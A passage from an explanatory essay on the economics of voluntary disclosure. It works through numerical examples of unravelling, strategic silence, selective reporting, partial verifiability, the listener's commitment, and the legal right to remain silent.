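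One of those equilibria is full disclosure. If the seller takes silence to mean a value of 1, silent buyers face a price of 1, so they lose nothing by revealing their values. The stakes are higher in insurance. A 2008 American law bars health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern that voluntary disclosure would become compulsory in practice. According to Ali and colleagues, the option to disclose can leave insured people better or worse off than a ban, depending on which equilibrium occurs.

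### When the speaker does not know what the audience wants

Speakers may also be unsure which facts will please a listener, since a fact that attracts some customers may put off others. De Meza (1984), in *Private disclosure*, argues that even when disclosure is free, an honest monopolist may reveal too little if customers rank products in different orders.

Bond and Zeng's post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog adds a second factor, the speaker's dislike of risk. Their example is a politician who doesn't know whether voters would admire a high income or prefer a low one that excuses his low tax bill. This uncertainty alone does not prevent unravelling, because speakers can still be ranked by how much they expect to gain from disclosure. But a risk-averse speaker may prefer silence if it makes her payoff less dependent on the listener's tastes.

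Suppose a firm's cash flow has a riskiness score of 0, 5 or 10. Half of investors like risk and pay the score they expect, while the other half dislike it and pay 10 minus that score. The firm does not know which kind of investor it will meet. If 45% of firms score 10, 25% score 5 and 30% score 0, there is an equilibrium in which only the firms with a score of 5 disclose:

| Firm | If it discloses | If it stays silent |
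|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 | 0 or 10 | 6 or 4 |
| Score of 5 | 5 for certain | 6 or 4 |
| Score of 10 | 10 or 0 | 6 or 4 |

All of these options yield 5 on average, so a risk-averse firm chooses the one that varies least. Investors infer from silence that the score is extreme, but the average they expect rises only from 5.75 to 6. This is slightly good news for investors who like risk and slightly bad news for the rest. Bond and Zeng find that speakers disclose less as they become more risk-averse, but more when the audience is more risk-averse, because such an audience dislikes the uncertainty that silence leaves.

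They cite findings that top business schools are less likely to disclose their rankings than schools in the middle. Their theory does predict silence at the extremes, but presumably almost every applicant prefers a higher-ranked school, so confidence seems a more natural explanation for the best schools' silence.

### When good speakers rely on their reputation

Harbaugh and To (2017) develop such an explanation in *False Modesty*. In their main example, quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. A speaker cannot prove her exact quality, but if it is at least 0.4, she can show a certificate at no cost. The listener also has her own information, such as word of mouth, which is favourable with a probability equal to the speaker's quality.

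If nobody shows a certificate, the listener estimates quality at 2/3 after favourable word of mouth and 1/3 otherwise. A speaker of quality 0.4 can therefore expect an average estimate of 0.47 by staying silent, and a speaker of quality 1 can expect 0.67. Now suppose the listener assumes that anyone who shows a certificate has quality 0.4, the minimum needed to get one. Showing a certificate would then lower the estimate a speaker can expect to 0.4, so everybody stays silent. In this equilibrium, the listener does not treat silence as a sign of low quality.

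The listener's suspicion of certificates is reasonable because speakers who barely qualify gain the most from showing them, while better speakers can rely on favourable word of mouth. This is an equilibrium even if the listener's own information is very weak, provided the standard is low enough or her prior expectations are high enough. Full disclosure by everyone who qualifies is also an equilibrium, and it becomes the only one if the standard rises above 0.5. Adding a second certificate at 0.6 has the same effect, because speakers who lack it can no longer be mistaken for the best.

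Sometimes only the middle types disclose in equilibrium, which economists call countersignalling. In Harbaugh and To's example, the probability of favourable word of mouth is the cube of the speaker's quality, which makes favourable reports more concentrated among the best speakers. Speakers between 0.4 and 0.87 show the certificate, while those above 0.87 stay silent along with those who have nothing to show. By Bayes' rule, silence then raises the estimate of quality from 0.80 to about 0.90 for a listener who has heard good things, but lowers it from 0.40 to about 0.24 for one who has not.

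As evidence, Harbaugh and To collected data on how faculty with doctorates used academic titles in 26 economics departments in one American state. At universities with doctoral programmes, 6 of 128 used a title such as "Dr" or "Professor" in their voicemail greeting, compared with 33 of 121 at other universities. On course syllabuses, the figures were 1 of 124 and 29 of 70. The pattern fits the theory, but differences in local custom could also explain it, and the counts do not show whether anyone thought less of the professors who used their titles.

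## When the speaker may not know of the flaw

Some owners have no report to show. In the market where 30% of cars are flawed, sound cars are worth $10,000 to buyers and flawed ones $6,000, suppose that one owner in five has never had her car inspected. Owners with a clean report show it, while those with a bad report or none keep quiet. Out of 1,000 cars, silent owners have all 300 flawed cars and 140 of the 700 sound ones, so a silent owner's car has a 68% chance of a flaw and sells for about $7,270.

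Similar rates of silence could not last when every owner had a report, but they can when some owners have none. An owner with a clean report gets $10,000 by showing it, an owner with a bad report would lose more than $1,200 by showing it, and an owner without a report has no choice.

Owners with bad reports can pass as uninspected owners because uninspected owners cannot prove that they have no report. A garage can confirm that it wrote a report, but nobody can confirm that no garage has written one. An uninspected car is worth $8,800 on average, so its owner would gladly prove that it had not been inspected. If she could, only owners with bad reports would stay silent, and their cars would sell for $6,000.

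In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) wanted to explain why managers withhold facts that competitors could not use against the company, such as forecasts of annual earnings. Releasing a forecast would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings, so the cost of disclosure is a poor explanation for silence. A better explanation is that managers may not have the information. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this idea further.

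### How many speakers can hide

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, disclosure is free, and the speaker knows her quality with probability p, whatever that quality is. Informed speakers above a threshold t disclose. The silent speakers then fall into two groups. The uninformed make up a share 1 − p of all speakers and have an average quality of 1/2. The informed speakers below the threshold make up a share pt and have an average quality of t/2. The listener pays the average quality of everyone who is silent, and a speaker at the threshold does equally well either way:

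t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. If s stands for the square root of 1 − p, the positive solution is

t = s / (1 + s)

The share of all speakers who stay silent is also s, and the share of silent speakers who are hiding something is 1 − s.

| Chance that the speaker is informed | Threshold, and value of silence | Speakers who stay silent | Silent speakers who are hiding something |
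|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even if only one speaker in a hundred is ignorant, informed speakers with a quality below a threshold of 0.09 can stay silent. Full disclosure returns only as p approaches 1, and only slowly, because the threshold shrinks roughly with the square root of the chance of ignorance. If one speaker in 10,000 is ignorant, the threshold is still about 0.01.

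The chance of a flaw given silence varies much more across the table. If a product counts as flawed when it is in the worst fifth, the chance of a flaw is 20% before anyone speaks. Silence raises that chance to 28% if half of speakers are informed, 40% if three-quarters are, and 92% if 99% are.

Unravelling still begins, but it soon stops because uninformed speakers always stay silent. If p = 0.5 and all informed speakers disclosed, silence would be worth 0.5, so informed speakers with values below 0.5 would choose silence instead. This would lower the value of silence to about 0.417, and those with values between 0.417 and 0.5 would then disclose. The value of silence would fall to about 0.414 and stay there.

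Smith proves that there is only one such equilibrium and that its threshold is always below the average quality. A speaker who knows that her product is average or better will therefore always disclose. He also cites Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer's finding that the value of silence in equilibrium is the lowest that any pattern of disclosure could produce. The silent group's average would rise if a speaker above the threshold joined it or if one below the threshold left it. The listener is therefore still as pessimistic as the facts allow, given that some speakers know nothing.

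Uninformed speakers receive less than their products are worth on average, because some informed speakers also stay silent to hide what they know. With p = 0.5, uninformed speakers and informed speakers who hide all receive 0.41, although the products of the first group are worth 0.5 on average and those of the second about 0.21.

Bertomeu and colleagues treat ignorance, like the fees discussed earlier, as a disclosure cost, but one that is either zero or infinite. A fixed fee silences a smaller share of speakers as the range of quality widens, whereas with ignorance the share stays the same. If quality ran from 0 to 10, the threshold at p = 0.5 would be 4.1, and 71% of speakers would still be silent. Smith derives the same result for values that follow a bell curve, where neither the average nor the spread affects how often managers disclose. He therefore doubts some empirical researchers'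 argument that firms disclose more when investors can already see that they are profitable.

He suggests using the model where investors cannot tell whether a manager has anything to show. A drug company's clinical trials fit well, since they produce verifiable results at times outsiders cannot predict. It is harder to believe that a manager knows nothing useful about her own firm's earnings. Ignorance is plainly not the reason when a company blacks out passages in a contract it has to file. The same equations also cover some other silent people, including a manager who doesn't care about the share price and one who knows the truth but cannot prove it.

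### When the speaker may have several findings

If a speaker has only one report, showing it settles the matter. But a speaker often has several findings, and the listener does not know how many. Milgrom suggested a model of this case but did not develop it. In *News Management and the Value of Firms*, Shin (1994) studied managers who do not lie but choose which news to release, and he let the market's trust in their disclosures vary.

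Suppose a company has ten projects, each as likely to succeed as to fail, and the manager has an even chance of knowing how each one turned out. She reports the successes she knows about and hides the failures. Each project is equally likely to be a known success, an unknown success, a known failure or an unknown failure, and investors hear only about the known successes. Only one of the other three cases is a success, so an unreported project has a 1/3 chance of having succeeded instead of 1/2.

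Investors give each unreported project a 1/3 chance of success. If a manager with ten projects reports six successes, investors expect about 7.3 in total, and if the manager reports two, they expect about 4.7. In both cases the manager has no reason to admit a failure, since that would lower the estimate for that project to zero. If managers knew 90% of outcomes, an unreported project would have only a 9% chance of success.

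Investors here have to be suspicious of good news as well as silence, because a manager who reports six successes may be hiding four failures or none.

A poor report also leaves more uncertainty than a good one. Two reported successes leave eight projects in doubt, while six leave four, so the remaining variance is twice as large in the first case. Shin (2003), in *Disclosures and Asset Returns*, therefore predicts that a company's returns will vary more after a poor disclosed outcome than after a good one. Ordinary public news need not have this effect, and Shin (2006) argues that researchers should account for the difference when they interpret share prices.

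If the speaker can decide how many tests to run, suspicion can make her run too many. Suppose buyers expect a laboratory to run ten tests. A laboratory that runs eight and passes all of them cannot prove that it skipped the other two, so buyers assume that it failed them. It may therefore pay for two more tests just to avoid that suspicion. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) summarises Henry's 2009 work on this kind of strategic disclosure, in which speakers who do their research in private may do extra research because listeners suspect them of selective reporting.

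### Whether to look for the flaw

So far, who is informed has been a matter of chance. But a seller can often choose whether to have a product tested, and the law can affect that choice. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) concluded that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory, a result they called paradoxical.

Suppose a seller initially knows no more than buyers about a product whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If buyers think he has not tested it, they pay 0.5. But he can secretly test it for 0.1, show any result above 0.5 and keep quiet about the rest. Half the time he then sells for 0.75 on average, and the other half he still gets 0.5. The test raises his expected revenue by 0.125, to 0.625, which more than covers its cost.

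Buyers who understand this will expect him to test and will offer him less if he stays silent, which gives him more reason to test. Once buyers are sure that every seller has tested, they take silence to mean a quality of zero, and unravelling is complete. Sellers disclose everything and earn 0.4 on average after paying for the test. They would all earn 0.5 if nobody tested, but a seller cannot prove that he has not tested.

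Now suppose the law requires sellers to publish any test result they have, and they comply. A seller who tests earns 0.4 on average, because he can no longer hide bad results. A seller who does not test earns 0.5, because buyers know he would have published a result if he had one. So no seller tests, and silence is no longer evidence of a flaw.

Whether that is a loss depends on how the information can be used. The test in this example only moves money from worse sellers to better ones, so society is better off without it. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes this kind of information from information that makes the product itself more valuable, for instance by revealing a fault in time for a repair. If a test that costs 0.1 adds 0.15 to a product's average value, a seller who must disclose the result will run it, because buyers will pay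 him for the improvement. If it adds only 0.05, he will not run it. Both choices are best for society. A seller who can hide bad results would run the test in both cases.

Shavell concludes that voluntary disclosure leads people to acquire too much information, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. The case is different for buyers, because a duty to disclose may remove their reason to acquire information. Suppose a mining company pays to survey a farm before making an offer. If it had to tell the farmer about any ore it found, he would raise his price, and the company might not recover the cost of the survey.

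The case for requiring sellers to disclose is weaker if they already suspect a flaw. A homeowner who has noticed damp patches knows that an inspection will probably find a problem, so a duty to disclose gives her more reason to avoid one. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome when owners know more than buyers even before investigating, and that voluntary disclosure can sometimes do better.

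When a product is dangerous, the information its seller avoids learning might have prevented injuries. American rules require drug developers to report serious and unexpected adverse events, as well as animal tests that suggest a significant risk to people. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) point out that a firm's incentive to learn about risks depends on whether it may keep quiet about bad results. A strict duty to disclose could leave the public less safe if it led firms to skip tests. This is a reason to require the tests as well as the disclosure, at least where a regulator can specify which tests matter.

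### Choosing what to find out

Sellers may also be able to choose how much a test will reveal. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) extend the result about the lowest value of silence from disclosure to the choice of test. They find that sellers choose the test and disclosure policy that together make silence worth as little as possible, and conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market.

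The earlier figures show why a seller might be content with a pass-fail test. Suppose half of all tests produce no result, and a seller whose product fails can claim that its test was one of them. With a pass mark of 0.41, products that pass sell for 0.71 on average, and all others sell for 0.41. An exact score would distinguish the better passes from the worse ones but would not raise the seller's expected price. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a higher pass mark could give buyers better information and reduce wasteful spending on tests.

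A seller has more to gain from a well-chosen test if the buyer makes a yes-or-no decision. Suppose 30% of products are good, and a buyer purchases a product only if it has at least a 50% chance of being good. A seller who learned the truth and disclosed it would make a sale 30% of the time. She could instead choose a lenient test that passes every good product and three in seven of the bad ones. Out of 100 products, 30 good and 30 bad ones would pass. A product that passed would have a 50% chance of being good, which is just enough for the buyer to purchase it, so she would make a sale 60% of the time.

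*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) gives a general condition under which the speaker hides nothing she knows. In the model, the speaker and listener start out equally ignorant about whether a state is high or low. The speaker can learn as much as she likes, at no cost and without being seen, and limits on what she can say stop her from misreporting some of her findings. Escudé proves that the listener ends up knowing everything the speaker has learned, provided some message would leave the speaker better off than the listener's starting belief does, even if the listener read it as sceptically as possible.

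The theorem covers cases where a speaker's proof is vague. Suppose our seller can prove only that her product has at least a 50% chance of being good, and buyers take this to mean 70% on average. She can then secretly switch to a more lenient test, one where a product that passes has exactly a 50% chance of being good. More products will pass, and buyers will still treat each pass as if it meant 70%. Buyers who anticipate the switch will take the claim to mean 50%, which is the sceptical reading. In most models of disclosure, chance determines what the seller knows, so she cannot adjust her information this way, and a vague claim might conceal something.

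So unravelling can succeed completely and still leave the listener badly informed, because the speaker has avoided learning more. Escudé finds that the listener does best when the speaker can prove only conclusive good news. A partial result would then not help our seller, because she could not prove it. She would find out for certain whether each product was good and sell only the good ones, and her silence would identify the bad ones.

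The result depends on the speaker being able to learn whatever she chooses, so it does not cover Dye's speakers, who are uninformed by chance. In a version of Dye's setting where evidence is costly, *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds that the listener can be worse off when she observes how the speaker gathers evidence. A speaker who is observed can commit to a particular investigation, and she will pick the one that serves her own interests.

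### Choosing projects that look good

The chance to hide bad results can also affect what people do before they have anything to disclose. In *Disclosure and Choice*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018) consider a manager who picks a project that investors cannot observe. She may later receive proof of how it turned out, which she can show or withhold. In the simplest version, she cares only about what investors believe the outcome is.

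One of her projects always yields 4. The other yields 0 or 6 with equal probability, an average of 3. Suppose she has a 40% chance of receiving proof of the outcome. If investors expect her to choose the safe project, they will assume an outcome of 4 when she says nothing. She can then secretly choose the risky project, show proof of a 6 if she receives it, and otherwise stay silent. Her expected payoff is 4.4, more than the 4 she would get from the safe project, so investors cannot reasonably expect her to choose the safe one.

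In equilibrium she chooses the risky project, and investors know it. They value silence at 2.25, and her average payoff is 3. If she switched to the safe project, she would get 4 when she had proof and 2.25 when she did not, an average of 2.95. She would be better off with no control over disclosure, since she would then choose the safe project and receive 4.

A payoff of 3 is 75% of what economists call the first best, the average outcome of the best available project. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the manager always gets at least 50% of it. The proof is short for the case where she picks one project for certain. Let F be the average outcome of the project she chooses, G the average outcome of the best project, and h the value of silence. Without proof she gets h whichever project she has chosen, so her choice depends only on what she would get with proof.

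1. With the best project and proof of its outcome, she would get at least G on average, because she could show any outcome above h and receive h for the rest.
2. With her chosen project and proof of its outcome, she gets at most F + h on average, since each outcome brings her either its own value or h, and no outcome is negative.
3. She prefers her chosen project, so F + h is at least G.
4. Silence is never good news about the chosen project, so h is at most F.

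Together, the last two steps imply that 2F is at least G.

Long shots can bring the manager very close to this limit. Suppose she has a 1% chance of receiving proof, and one project yields 100 with 1% probability and nothing otherwise, an average of 1. In one equilibrium, she picks this project over one that yields 1.98 for certain. She could almost never prove that she had chosen the better project, so she would get little credit for it.

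The limit of 50% assumes that outcomes cannot be negative. If losses could be arbitrarily large, so could the harm. The worst case is better when the manager also cares about the true outcome. If that outcome makes up a quarter of her payoff and investors' belief the rest, she achieves at least 75% of the first best. If she is certain to receive proof, unravelling removes the distortion, because she can no longer pass off a bad result as a lack of evidence.

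Projects also differ in how easily anyone can prove their results, and this can do more damage. Suppose one project yields 4 for certain but never produces evidence, while another yields 0 or 2 with equal probability and always produces evidence. If investors expect the second project, they take silence to mean 0. A manager who chose the first would receive nothing because she could not prove its result, so she chooses the second, which yields 1 on average. Scepticism about silence brings out the truth when everyone can prove it, but here it penalises a manager for choosing a better project whose result she cannot prove.

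A challenger who wants investors to think badly of the project has the opposite effect, because he reveals bad outcomes and hides good ones. If only he can receive proof, the manager becomes too cautious. Suppose he always learns the outcome, and she can choose between a certain 1 and an even chance of 0 or 100. If investors expect her to choose the certain 1, she gains nothing by gambling, because he would reveal a 0 but stay silent about a 100, and investors would then assume a 1. She can therefore end up choosing the certain 1 even though the gamble is worth 50 on average.

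If both sides can receive proof, the two distortions work against each other. Without a challenger, a manager who has a 60% chance of proof and cares only about what investors believe is guaranteed about 71% of the first best. A challenger with a 40% chance of proof raises this to about 82%, and one with a 60% chance to 100%. When the two have equal access, the manager's chances to hide bad outcomes exactly offset the challenger's chances to hide good ones, so she does best by choosing the project with the highest average outcome.

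## When not every claim can be proved or checked

Proving an argument sound requires checking every step, but a single faulty step proves it flawed. Similarly, a rival dealer can prove a car defective by pointing to one cracked part, while the owner would have to show that every part works to prove it sound. In the cases so far, speakers who knew the truth could usually prove all of it. Many speakers, however, can prove only part of it, or face a listener who has time to check only part.

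Suppose a product has two components, each with an independent 20% chance of a flaw, and the product is sound only if both components are. The seller knows the condition of both but can show a buyer only one. Out of 100 products, 64 have two sound components, 32 have one and 4 have none. Every seller with a sound component shows it, so a buyer can infer from silence that both are flawed. But a buyer who sees a sound component learns only that the product is not one of those 4. The probability that both components are sound is now 64/96, or two-thirds, barely above the original 64%.

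If she had picked the component herself and found it sound, the probability would be 80%. The seller's freedom to choose matters even more when there are more components. If there are ten and the seller shows nine sound ones, the tenth has a 71% chance of being flawed. This is because products with exactly one flaw are two and a half times as common as products with none, and their sellers always leave out the flawed component.

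A buyer can protect herself by insisting on seeing a particular component. If she expects to see the first of two, a seller who shows the second reveals that the first is flawed. Of every 100 sellers, 80 can show a sound first component, and 64 of those 80 have a sound product, so the probability that the product is sound is again 80%.

### Which partial proofs are enough

Disclosure can still unravel when claims can be only partly proved. Sobel's pianist can prove only a minimum level of skill, but a listener can take that minimum as her true level, as buyers did with the label on Grossman's apples. Escudé credits Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990) with introducing partial verifiability into models of disclosure. In the simplest case, every speaker wants to pass for a higher type. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, show that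 full revelation then requires each type to have a proof that no lower type could give. The pianist has such a proof, but the seller with two sound components does not, because a seller with only one sound component could give the same proof.

Speakers may also disagree about which type they want to pass for, as with the job applicant who fears seeming overqualified. Seidmann and Winter (1997) extended the unravelling result to speakers whose preferences depend on their type. In such cases, the listener needs another way to decide which reading of a message is worst.

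Hagenbach and colleagues start from what they call the masquerade relation. One type wants to masquerade as another if she would gain from the listener mistaking her for it. As in the model of buyers who disclose their values, the worst-case type for a message is a type that could send it and that no other possible sender wants to masquerade as. If the listener attributes every message to its worst-case type, no sender gains by using a message to hide her type.

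In a version of their three-type example, job applicants are junior, mid-level or senior. Juniors would like to pass for mid-level but not for senior, because they could not handle a senior job. Mid-level applicants would like to pass for senior, and seniors do not want to pass for anything else. An applicant can rule out either of the other two grades but not both, so she cannot prove her own.

| What the applicant proves | Who could prove it | How the employer reads it |
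|---|---|---|
| Not senior | Junior or mid-level | Junior |
| Not junior | Mid-level or senior | Mid-level |
| Not mid-level | Junior or senior | Senior |
| Nothing | Anyone | Junior |

Seniors prove that they are not mid-level, mid-level applicants prove that they are not junior, and juniors prove that they are not senior. Each grade gives a different proof, so the employer learns every applicant's grade. A junior could pass as a senior by proving that she is not mid-level, but she does not want to.

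Now suppose no applicant can prove that she is not mid-level. A senior applicant can then prove only that she is not junior. Mid-level applicants will prove the same thing, so the employer can no longer tell senior and mid-level applicants apart. Letting mid-level applicants prove their exact grade would not help, because they would rather pass for senior.

In this example, junior applicants want to pass for mid-level and mid-level applicants for senior, but senior applicants don't want to pass for anyone else. The masquerade relation is therefore acyclic, meaning that no chain of such wishes leads back to the type where it began. Hagenbach and colleagues prove that every message has a worst-case type if the relation is acyclic. In that case, a fully revealing equilibrium exists if and only if each type has a message for which it is the worst-case type.

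In their example of a hidden bias, a minister has to choose between policies A and B. Her adviser has a study that favours one of them, which he can show or withhold. He also has a favourite policy, but she does not know which it is. If she takes silence to mean that the study favours A, advisers who like A but have a study favouring B will keep quiet. If she takes it to mean that the study favours B, advisers who like B but have a study favouring A will keep quiet. Each of these two types wants to pass for the other, and this loop leaves her with no worst-case type to assume when an adviser is silent. If she knew which policy he liked, she could assume that a study he withheld went against it.

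The minister may still be able to discourage silence by keeping the status quo, adopting neither policy, when she hears nothing. This works if she prefers the status quo to guessing between the policies, and if every adviser likes the status quo even less than the policy he opposes.

Words can sometimes supply part of what a proof leaves out. In one of Wu's examples, half of a firm's applicants are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. A degree proves that an applicant is skilled, but not at what. Every applicant values the finance job twice as much as the accounting job. In one equilibrium, analysts show their degrees and ask for the finance job, while accountants show theirs and ask for each job half the time. The firm gives the accounting job to everyone with a degree who asks for it, but the finance job to only half of those who ask, because a third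 of them are accountants. An accountant therefore does equally well by asking for either job. The firm can be certain that an applicant who shows no degree is unskilled, even though a degree doesn't prove which skill its holder has.

Some proofs can never be complete. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) models a new hedge fund that trades with its own money before it approaches investors, who do not know when it started. The manager can leave out the early part of the trading record, so however long a record she shows, investors cannot rule out an earlier run of losses. In equilibrium, some managers disclose early losses that they could have hidden. If managers always cut their records at the most flattering point, and showed nothing when every possible cut had more bad weeks than good ones, silence would look so bad that those with only slightly poor records would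 do better to show them.

### When the listener can check only one thing

Even when every fact can be checked, the listener may not have time to check them all. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, give the example of an employer who wants to hire a worker only if he performed well enough on average in two previous jobs, but has time to interview only one of the worker's former employers.

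In their main numerical example, the worker's performances in both jobs are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Hiring is right if the two performances add up to at least 1. If the employer ignores what the worker says, she can do no better than check the first job and hire him if he scored at least 1/2. She then makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

She can do better by letting the worker choose which job she checks, and hiring him if that score is at least some cut-off z, where z is 1/2 or more. Two kinds of mistake remain:

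- She rejects workers who scored below z in both jobs but whose scores add up to at least 1. On a square with one score along each side, these workers fill a triangle with two sides of length 2z − 1, so they make up (2z − 1)²/2 of all workers.
- She hires workers who scored at least z in one job but whose scores add up to less than 1. They fill two triangles, each with two sides of length 1 − z, and make up (1 − z)² of all workers.

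The total is smallest where its slope, 2(2z − 1) − 2(1 − z), equals zero, which gives z = 2/3. The error rate is then 1/18 + 1/9, or 1/6. A worker who cannot show a score of at least 2/3 is probably not good enough, but one in eight such workers is. One in five of the workers she hires is not good enough.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better, even one that uses random checks. For example, the employer should hire a worker with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, but reject one with scores of 0.6 and 0.1 and another with scores of 0.2 and 0.5. Either of the last two could claim to have the first worker's scores and would pass a check of the score he shares with that worker. So whatever the employer does in response to that claim, she either turns away the good worker or hires one of the others. If her checks are random, the probabilities of a mistake for the three workers must add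 up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle, after the shape the three points make on the square. By dividing half of the square into such groups of three, they show that the error rate cannot fall below 1/6.

Letting the speaker choose what to show is not always wise. In the example with two components, a buyer who accepts any product whose seller can show one sound component is wrong 32% of the time. If she always inspects the first component instead, she is wrong only 16% of the time. Choice helps in the worker's case because he knows where he did well, and a very good performance in one job can make up for a poor one in the other, whereas a sound component cannot make up for a flawed one.

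Random checks help most when one fact means little without the other. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and a judge has time to question only one of them. If each witness has given one of three equally likely accounts, their accounts match a third of the time. The judge can't learn whether they match by hearing only one. But she can ask the lawyer to state what both witnesses said and then question one of them at random. If the accounts differ, an honest lawyer will pass either check. If they match, he has to misreport one of them, and she has an even chance of catching him. Her error rate is 1/6, compared with 2/9 for the best rule without randomness.

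The same method would not help the employer. Half the workers fall short of her standard, and each of them could exaggerate one score without being caught half the time, so she would be wrong a quarter of the time. For two evenly spread values, Glazer and Rubinstein prove that random checks are unnecessary if a higher value always counts in the speaker's favour and a mixture of any two unacceptable cases is also unacceptable.

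With three facts, random checks can help even if the listener only cares how many are favourable. Suppose each fact is equally likely to be favourable or not, and the listener wants to accept if at least two are. If the speaker names two as favourable and the listener checks one of those at random, she is wrong 3/16 of the time, while the best fixed rule is wrong 1/4 of the time.

With two facts, the best rule errs at most a third of the time, and the only randomness it needs is a fair coin toss. A long argument is much harder to check. If one step in a hundred is faulty, checking a single step at random has a 1% chance of finding it, so a judge in an AI debate has reason to want an opponent who can say where to look.

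### Committing in advance to a reading of silence

A rule such as the 2/3 cut-off is useful only if the speaker believes the listener will stick to it. The listener might be tempted to abandon the rule once she has seen the evidence, or she might do better by announcing that she will read silence more harshly than she otherwise would.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, show that the employer has no reason to abandon her cut-off. Suppose every worker shows the better of his two scores, t. The other score is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to t, and hiring him is right if it is at least 1 − t. The probability of this is

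(2t − 1)/t

which is above 1/2 exactly when t is above 2/3. A score of 0.6 would suggest a 60% chance that the worker was good enough if the employer had picked the job herself. Since he picked it, the chance is only one in three.

Her inference depends on what she thinks workers do. *Selected Facts*, which studies a closely related problem, finds that speakers do not always show their strongest fact in the equilibrium that is best for them, so the listener has to allow for understatement.

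Glazer and Rubinstein prove a general version for a speaker who chooses what to show and a listener who can only accept or reject. If there are finitely many possible states, the listener would be willing to follow any rule that is best for her, even without a commitment. Randomness does not help her here, because the speaker has already decided what she will see.

The listener's best rule for accepting a claim can look arbitrary. Suppose a speaker wants to persuade a listener that at least three of five people support a proposal, but has time to quote only two. Each person is equally likely to support or oppose it. If the listener accepts any two supporters, she is wrong 10 times in 32. Now suppose three of the people are women and two are men, and she accepts only two supporters of the same sex. Any three supporters include such a pair, so a speaker whose claim is true can always persuade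 her. She is wrong only when there are exactly two supporters and they are of the same sex, which happens 4 times in 32. If the speaker quotes one man and one woman, she can infer that he had no same-sex pair to quote.

Commitment can be valuable when there are three possible responses. The numbers in Glazer and Rubinstein's counterexample fit an office that can grant a claimant full relief, partial relief or none. Forty per cent of claimants deserve full relief but have no documents. The rest deserve partial relief and have a payslip that proves it, but they can hide the payslip. The office gains 1 from the right award, loses 1 from the wrong one and gets 0 if it refuses relief. Its best policy is to grant partial relief to claimants who show a payslip and nothing to everyone else, which gives it an average of 0.6 per claimant.

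But under this policy everyone who shows no payslip deserves full relief, so the office would want to give it to them. If claimants expected that, those with payslips would hide them. Without a binding commitment to the policy, the office averages only 0.2.

Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, identify conditions under which commitment is worthless even if the listener can choose from a whole range of rewards:

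- The speaker can reveal all of her evidence or only some of it.
- Every type of speaker wants the highest possible reward.
- There is a right reward for each type, and the listener wants the actual reward to be as close to it as possible.
- The speaker leans slightly towards the truth. She reveals everything if this pays as well as revealing less, and there is a tiny chance that she reveals everything regardless.

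The relief office violates the third condition, because it considers partial relief worse than none for someone who deserves full relief.

The working-paper version, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), illustrates the result with a professor negotiating his salary with a dean. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. The dean wants to pay each professor what he is worth. Without a commitment, only those with good evidence show it, and the dean pays silent professors 50, the average value of the rest.

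The dean could get professors with bad evidence to reveal it by promising to pay anyone who stayed silent slightly less than 30. But professors with no evidence would then get 30 less than they are worth. If the dean's loss is the square of the gap between salary and value, his average loss would triple from 150 to 450. The other way is to raise the salary for bad evidence above the salary for silence, but that would pay more to professors who are worth less. His best policy is to pay both groups 50, the same salary as without a commitment.

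The leaning towards truth rules out equilibria in which the listener is too suspicious of evidence. Suppose that some professors with good evidence also have bad evidence. Those with only good evidence make up 20% of all professors and are worth 102, while those with both make up 5% and are worth 42. If the dean assumes that anyone who shows good evidence is hiding something bad, he will offer 42 for it. Everyone then stays silent and gets 60, the average value of all professors, so the dean never sees evidence that could correct his assumption. The fourth condition requires him to take unexpected evidence at face value, so he must offer 102 for good evidence.

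Commitment helps again if speakers do not all want as much as possible. In another of Hart and colleagues' examples, half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and the other half have bad evidence and are worth 30. Those with bad evidence want a salary close to 50, because a higher one would bring duties they dislike. Without a commitment, they hide their evidence and the dean pays everyone 45. If he instead promises 30 for bad evidence and slightly more than 70 for silence, they will reveal it, because 30 is closer to 50. By overpaying for silence, the dean cuts his average loss from 225 to about 50. The promise has to be binding, because once those with bad evidence have revealed it, he will know that a silent professor is worth only 60.

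Hart and colleagues apply their theorem to the right to remain silent. American law does not let a judge or jury hold a defendant's silence against him. They argue that courts should allow this, because a court that committed to the best possible policy would draw the same inferences from silence as an ordinary Bayesian listener. This follows if the only aim is to match punishment to guilt and every defendant simply wants the lightest punishment. But a defendant may stay silent to protect someone else, and a right to silence can also protect suspects from pressure to confess, which the model leaves out.

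## When the silent party could lie instead

Hart and colleagues argue for letting courts draw inferences from silence. Like the unravelling proof, their argument assumes that speakers can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. But a suspect in a police interview often has nothing to offer except a story, and a guilty suspect can make one up.

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham attacked the right to silence in the 1820s with reasoning much like unravelling. He argued that an innocent suspect wants to speak, to "dissipate the cloud which surrounds his conduct", and that only guilty suspects want to stay silent. He concluded that a court that ignores silence helps only criminals.

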